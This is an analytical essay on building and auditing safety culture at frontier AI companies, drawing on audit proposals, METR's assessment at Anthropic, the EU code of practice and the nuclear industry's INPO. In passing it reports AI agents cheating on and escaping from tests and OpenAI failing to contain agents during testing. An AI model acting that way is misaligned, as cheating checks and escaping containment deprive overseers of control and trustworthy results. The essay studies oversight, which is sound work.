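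Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine particular systems. At the second, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on what the company tells them and assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach this level soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

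For safety culture, the second level would already be a big improvement. An auditor could pick several past launches at random, find every unexplained test result and trace what happened to each one. The auditor could then ask the people involved whether the records were complete.

What an auditor learns from interviews depends partly on who chooses the staff to interview. Suppose that five of a company's 100 safety staff know about a concern that managers suppressed. If the auditor picks people at random, the chance of interviewing at least one of the five is about 42% with ten interviews and about 84% with 30. If managers pick them, the chance may be zero. Even random selection is useful only if staff believe their answers will stay confidential.

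A company can also look good by choosing a friendly auditor or by settling difficult questions in conversations that leave no record. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. Some of the paper's contributors work at organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research. These contributors have relevant experience, but their organisations could benefit if audits became common.

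METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows both the value and the limits of access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

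An outsider with only the August report would have had little chance of discovering this. The finding is more credible because METR was willing to contradict its host, and Anthropic deserves some credit for letting the criticism appear.

But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable safety concern, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and a reader can't tell which reason mattered more for any particular redaction. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and sometimes to regulators, with a shorter version for the public. It would also help if someone outside the company made the final decision on what to remove.

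METR was studying the speed of progress, so its report can't show whether an Anthropic engineer could stop a launch. At OpenAI, too, the questions METR had agreed to study didn't include why staff let the tests continue. A company can exploit this kind of narrow scope by inviting outsiders to examine only what it does well. An audit of safety culture would have to include the decisions the company would least like to discuss.

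### The EU's examples of a healthy culture

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists several indicators of a healthy risk culture. One, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, is that a company tells its workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year. Others are that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and that staff use the internal reporting channels and the company acts on their reports.

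A company can satisfy the first with one email a year. The others are much more useful because they depend on what staff and managers do. But the code offers them only as examples, and sets no minimum number of reports or deadline for acting on a report. A company could emphasise the annual email and a favourable survey while saying little about its reporting channels.

Even the use of a reporting channel is ambiguous evidence of safety culture. If staff file 500 reports and 480 are about broken air conditioning, the channel is busy but may have nothing to do with the safety of the company's models. An outsider would need to know what the reports were about and what changed because of them.

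### Four indicators and how to game them

Outsiders could answer some of these questions using the four behavioural indicators below. No frontier AI company currently publishes all four, and a company that wanted to look good could distort any of them.

| Indicator | How a company could game it | How to make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a concern to an answer | Send quick replies that settle nothing, or count only closed cases | Include open cases, and ask whoever raised the concern whether the reply answered it |
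| Near misses reported | Encourage trivial reports | Compare the reports with events that software logged automatically |
| Releases delayed on safety grounds | Announce a date nobody expects to meet, or relabel an ordinary delay | Read the schedules and test results written before the decision |
| Results of staged anomalies | Warn the reviewers, or plant an obvious flaw | Let an outsider choose the flaw and the launch |

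Suppose staff raise 100 concerns in a year. The company answers 80 minor ones within a day, but 20 serious ones are still open after three months. If the company counts only closed cases, its average response time is a day or less. The median is also a day or less, even with the open cases included. The most useful figure is the number of serious concerns still open, so the company should report that number and how long those concerns have waited.

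A high number of near-miss reports is usually a better sign than a low one, as Edmondson's hospital study suggested, but the number is easy to inflate, so an auditor should compare the reports with the company's software logs. If the logs show 50 skipped safety tests, the reporting system is probably working if staff reported 40 of them, and probably not if they reported five. The company could still cheat by changing what the software logs, so the auditor should check for that too.

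Delayed releases are too rare to use as a score. If each launch had a 10% chance of revealing a problem that justified a delay, a perfectly careful company would still have about a 35% chance of no delays in ten launches. So a year with no delays is weak evidence of carelessness. One well-documented delay is more informative, especially if the records include what the company found, who stopped the launch and what changed before the release.

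Staged anomalies come closest to testing the culture directly, but they are the easiest to prepare for. If the company always plants a wrong figure in the appendix, reviewers will learn to check the appendix. An outsider could vary the type of flaw, but the company would have to trust them with confidential results.

Faking several indicators at once is harder than faking one. If managers encourage hundreds of trivial near-miss reports, response times will rise unless the company hires more people to answer them. An auditor could make gaming harder still by waiting until the end of the year to choose which teams' records to examine. Managers would then have to keep all their records in good order or risk the auditor choosing ones they had neglected.

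## Whether a safety culture can be built on purpose

Susan Silbey, a sociologist at MIT, thinks most advice on improving a company's safety culture is based on a mistaken idea of what a culture is. The idea is that leaders can install a better culture by training staff, rewarding people who report problems and writing better procedures.

### The instrumental view and Silbey's objection

Le Coze (2019), in *How safety culture can make us think*, recalls that researchers had divided into two camps by about 2000. One wanted to shape and control safety culture, and the other wanted to understand it as something people create together. Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, is in the second camp and argues that a culture is both a product of what people do every day and the context in which they make sense of it. People who already have habits, rivals and bosses will adapt any new procedure in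 ways its designers can't predict.

Her main complaint is that writing on safety culture rarely mentions power. Lower-level staff often know about a danger but can't get their superiors to believe them. If the company then declares that safety is everyone's responsibility, the blame for an accident tends to fall on the people with the least authority.

One of her examples is BP's refinery at Texas City, where an explosion in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP named worker fatigue as one of the root causes. An independent panel replied that the workers were tired because managers relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more people.

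Kroll and colleagues apply the objection to AI, borrowing Silbey's comparison to warn that engineers cannot install a culture the way they install an operating system. A culture can make it acceptable for a junior employee to overrule a senior one, but the junior employee's decision will stand only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one.

If the instrumental view is right, a good programme should have similar effects at different companies, and a company should become safer as it completes the programme. If Silbey is right, the effects depend on who has power, and a company can complete every step without becoming much safer.

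BP's later history fits Silbey's prediction better. After Texas City, an independent expert monitored how well the company carried out the panel's recommendations. In his report for 2009, he found that BP's American refineries had met nearly all of that year's milestones on schedule, though much work remained. In April 2010, a blowout at a BP well destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, found that BP and its contractors had made a series of decisions that saved time and money without fully appreciating the risks. The refinery programme was never meant to cover drilling, so the blowout isn't evidence that it failed at the refineries, but it shows that one part of a company can meet its safety milestones while another becomes unsafe.

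Silbey's view also has a weakness, because it is compatible with almost any result. It leaves more room for deliberate change than it first appears to. She cites Vaughan's finding that American air traffic controllers openly discuss even the smallest mishaps, which helps them notice trouble in a way that NASA's organisation did not. Another organisation could adopt that routine, though it couldn't be sure how it would work there.

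Some practical advice is consistent with both views. A company should change what people have the power to do, for example by giving safety testers their own budget. It should agree in advance which findings will stop a launch, so that nobody has to argue for the same standard again each time. It should also let outsiders watch ordinary work, since insiders stop noticing what has become normal. The instrumental view supports these measures because they change incentives, and Silbey's view supports them because they create what she calls countervailing power. There is much less support for training alone, which is consistent with the mixed results from hospitals.

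### American nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The best evidence that a safety culture can be built on purpose is what American nuclear companies did after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, in which a valve stuck open. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, the same kind of failure had occurred eleven times before, but the companies had not told each other about it. Many executives regarded a nuclear plant as just another power station and left its daily operation to others.

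A presidential commission told the nuclear power industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. In December 1979 the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), with a retired admiral from the nuclear navy as its first chief executive. INPO's list of safety culture traits came much later.

INPO's first means of influence is peer inspection. *Changing Business as Usual* describes how this worked in about 2010. A team of about 20 people inspected each plant every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The process took five or six weeks, including two at the plant. INPO then gave the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5.

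Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 companies and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. INPO did not publish the grades, but it told the federal regulator about serious problems.

The second lever is insurance. Insurers use INPO's ratings to set premiums, and investors use them to judge companies' shares. Devanney, a nuclear advocate who thinks INPO does far more for safety than the regulator does, says a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure.

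The third is shared liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all American reactors have to contribute. By the late 1990s, according to the NRC, they could owe up to $83.9 million per reactor for a single accident, or more than $8 billion across about 100 reactors. Each company therefore had a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

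Devanney thinks the companies founded INPO because of this liability. That seems doubtful, because in 1979 the maximum was only $5 million per reactor. The companies probably had more to fear from the public and the government, who might have closed every plant after a second accident. Earth Track, a group that studies energy subsidies, calls the effect of shared liability on safety "far from proven" and points to the near misses since 1979.

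Silbey argues that insurance and regulation used to make prevention profitable, and that talk of safety culture became popular as governments were dismantling that system. INPO is compatible with her view because, although its founders set out to change attitudes, they also gave insurers, rival executives and the regulator ways to put pressure on careless plants.

### What INPO achieved

American nuclear plants improved a great deal. In 1980 the average plant had 7.3 unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation, or about one year, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) reported that the industry had reduced these shutdowns by almost 90% by 1995. The plants also produced more electricity. In the early 1980s, producing 70% of a reactor's capacity counted as excellent, but the median for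 2017–2019 was 91%.

The cause of the improvement is much harder to establish, because every plant belonged to INPO, which left no comparison group. Nuclear News, the industry's trade magazine, credits INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission credits its own stricter regulation. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces nuclear safety culture to the protesters who learned enough engineering to challenge each plant. *NEI 20-04, The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance*, from the industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, lists the companies' own culture, the regulator, INPO and better rules together. This explanation is probably closest to the truth, though it leaves out how much each factor mattered.

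The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded after Chernobyl as a "global INPO", is a rough comparison. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences found that WANO had no real authority and no effective financial incentives, so it mainly shared information. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which followed the Bhopal disaster, also relied largely on peer pressure. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members were reducing pollution no faster than other chemical companies. Both cases suggest that peer review does less when members face no penalty for ignoring it.

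Even INPO didn't catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaks had corroded through more than six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The industry had known about such leaks since 1990, and INPO had been inspecting plants for over twenty years.

The industry also had an unusual advantage, because an unplanned shutdown is both a safety event and a loss of income. An AI company that makes its agents more reliable may likewise become both safer and more profitable. But it earns nothing by spending an extra month testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, unless it would otherwise have to pay for the harm.

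### Whether the nuclear model would work for AI

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, thinks AI companies should learn from nuclear plants. He had led the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he called for layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

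An AI version of INPO would depend on several conditions that held in nuclear power. The first is that an accident at one company hurts the others. This is partly true of AI, since a catastrophe would bring strict regulation for everyone. But after a smaller accident, customers may move to a competitor. In 1979, most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so they could not take each other's customers.

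Shared liability could give AI companies a financial reason to prevent accidents at their competitors. Suppose a company would owe $10 billion if a competitor caused a catastrophe. A $50 million inspection that reduced the chance of that catastrophe by one percentage point would cut the company's expected liability by $100 million, twice what the inspection cost. Without shared liability, the company would gain little from the inspection and might even profit from the accident. AI companies have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act. A legislature creating one would have to make the company at fault pay much more than the others, or companies would pay less for their own carelessness than they do now.

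Peers must also be able to inspect each other without stealing secrets. ExxonMobil's chief executive told the Deepwater Horizon commission that "safety is not proprietary", but safety information at an AI company often is. Anthropic thought the evidence METR found most informative there could help competitors move faster. Inspectors on loan from a rival would see this kind of material. Permanent inspectors who had agreed not to work for a developer for a few years would pose less risk to secrets, but they would lose touch with the technology sooner.

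The inspectors also need to know what good practice looks like. Nuclear inspectors could learn this by comparing about a hundred reactors that changed slowly. AI inspectors would have far fewer companies to compare, and the models would have changed by the next visit. They could still judge whether a company had followed up its unexplained test results, because that doesn't require agreement on what makes a model safe.

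Finally, INPO had the backing of a regulator, the NRC, that could close a plant. *Changing Business as Usual* insists that self-policing can supplement government oversight but not replace it. In 2004 the US securities regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to foresee the losses on their mortgage investments, the regulator's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed". AI companies now face some legal duties in California and the EU, but no regulator supervises their daily work as closely as the NRC supervises a reactor.

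The private meeting would be the easiest part to copy. The heads of the frontier AI companies are few enough to meet in one room, where an assessor could grade each company in front of the others. Embarrassment might lead some of them to improve, but WANO and Responsible Care suggest that the effect would be small unless insurers or regulators also acted on the grades.

### Learning by releasing models

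Robinson also criticises OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and improving its safeguards, which the company calls iterative deployment. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson writes that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable.

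OpenAI replied that it is tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it is keeping the capabilities of its models within the limits of what it can handle safely. These measures could make each trial less dangerous. But in the reply as reported, OpenAI doesn't say whether it thinks trial and error is still acceptable.

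The general case for gradual release is good. Some faults appear only when millions of people use a model in ways that no tester imagined. Governments and other institutions also get time to adapt, and a company that releases many small improvements avoids one large jump with unknown effects. Research on safe organisations doesn't settle the question. Silbey points out that early high-reliability theorists praised organisations that did without trial-and-error learning, while later ones praised organisations for it.

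Much depends on how quickly failures become more serious. If each launch has a 5% chance of a serious failure, a company that makes 12 launches has a 46% chance of at least one. That may be acceptable while the failures are small and the company learns from them. But if the harm a failure would do doubled with each launch, the company would have to halve the chance of failure each time to keep the expected harm constant. By the twelfth launch, the chance would have to be about 0.002%, and twelve launches would be far too few to show that the company had achieved this.

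Gradual release therefore suits mistakes that a company can see and undo. If a model gives bad legal advice, its developer can usually correct it within days. But nobody can recall instructions for a biological weapon or a stolen copy of the model. Gradual release also does nothing about dangers that arise before a launch. Robinson cites OpenAI's failure to contain its agents during tests, before the model was released to the public.

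Nuclear companies also learn from experience, but mostly from small events, and they share the lessons before accidents happen. AI companies could do this without giving up gradual release. A developer could tell its competitors within a week that an agent tried to escape, leaving out commercially sensitive details as INPO leaves out the name of the plant.

### Manheim's obstacles, three years later

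In a 2023 preprint, David Manheim gave several reasons why a safety culture would be harder to build in AI than in older industries. Some of these obstacles are smaller now.

| Obstacle | In 2023 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear failure modes | Developers disagreed about what could go wrong, so they had few routines to practise | Eased: agents have cheated and escaped from tests, and staff can study the records |
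| Weak feedback | The worst harms were rare, lay in the future and would mostly fall on other people | Partly eased: OpenAI has faced investigations and shelved a model, but the public would still bear most of a catastrophe |
| No common profession | Developers took their norms from universities and start-ups | Little changed: developers need no licence, and AI agents now do much of the work |
| Fast growth | Companies hired many people who had no particular interest in safety | Worse: models improve faster, and staff have less time to understand each one |

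The first change may be the most useful. In 2023, a company that wanted to run a safety drill had to invent a dangerous scenario. Now a company can ask new staff to read the alerts that OpenAI received in June 2026 and decide whether to stop the test. The risk is that staff will learn to expect another incident involving a message board, and the next model will do something different.

The lack of a common profession matters more than it may seem. INPO could recruit people who had trained in the nuclear navy and already shared its standards. An engineer who moves between AI companies has no professional body to support her if she refuses to approve a launch. If she discusses the problem with engineers at other companies, her employer may treat the conversation as a leak. OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed will probably make such conversations rarer, whoever was right.

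### Competition and growth

Competition can damage a culture without anyone deciding to take a risk. If a company shortens its tests for every launch because a rival is close behind, new staff will think that short tests are normal. Kroll and colleagues list talk of an "AI race" and rapid product cycles among the signs of a permanent rush. An executive who wants a better culture under these conditions is asking staff to act as if they had more time than the schedule allows.

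An agreement to slow down would help, because no company would fall behind its competitors by keeping it. According to Constantin, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants all developers to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supports him. But an executive can support such a plan without giving anything up until a competitor is about to launch. The agreement would need inspections like those that held nuclear plants to INPO's standards.

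Growth also dilutes a culture. After three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson wrote that he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". If a company doubles its staff every year, people who have been there that long make up about 9% of the workforce, even if none leave. New staff then learn how to behave mostly from other recent arrivals. This may help a company replace bad habits, but it also means the company has to keep teaching its good ones.

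### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on safety-minded staff to leave the frontier AI companies. The advice is contentious because resignations can put pressure on a company but can also remove the people most likely to question it.

AI companies depend on scarce experts, so a threat to leave can be powerful. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in late 2023 and reinstated him five days later after pressure from employees and investors (Fortune, 2025). Nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, but they were supporting their chief executive, and a small group of safety researchers has much less power. A single resignation seems to work best when it reveals something that others can check. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement helped expose its terms, and the company changed them.

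The argument for staying is that somebody has to ask the questions. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman described how, when an organisation gets worse, the members who care most about quality and would complain most effectively are often the first to leave.

Suppose five people at an AI company's launch reviews are willing to question a strange result, and each has an independent 30% chance of noticing it and speaking up. The chance that at least one does is 83%. If one person leaves, it falls to 76%, which the company may hardly notice. If three leave, it falls to 51%. Each of the three could reasonably think that leaving would make little difference, but together their departures would remove much of the company's protection. Their replacements are also likely to be people who were less worried about working there.

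OpenAI has already lost many such people. Fortune (2024) named eight safety researchers who had left, including a co-founder, in addition to the two leaders of the Superalignment team. Nobody can show that these departures caused the weak monitoring of 2026. If the two employees who warned executives about the monitoring are right that nothing changed, keeping people who ask questions isn't enough.

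The right choice therefore depends on what an employee can still change. An engineer who can delay a launch, or who regularly persuades someone who can, probably does more good by staying. An engineer whose objections never reach anyone with that power loses little influence by leaving, and may be more useful to a regulator or an outside research group. The choice also depends on whether her work mainly makes models safer or helps the company build them faster. Her presence may also reassure the public that someone responsible is in charge, and if that is false, she has a reason to leave.

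Employees may misjudge their own influence, especially if they have a large salary and shares to lose. An engineer can guard against this by writing down, a year in advance, what her objections would have to achieve for her to stay. If she leaves, the company's board should ask her for a list of her unresolved concerns and assign each one to somebody who is staying.
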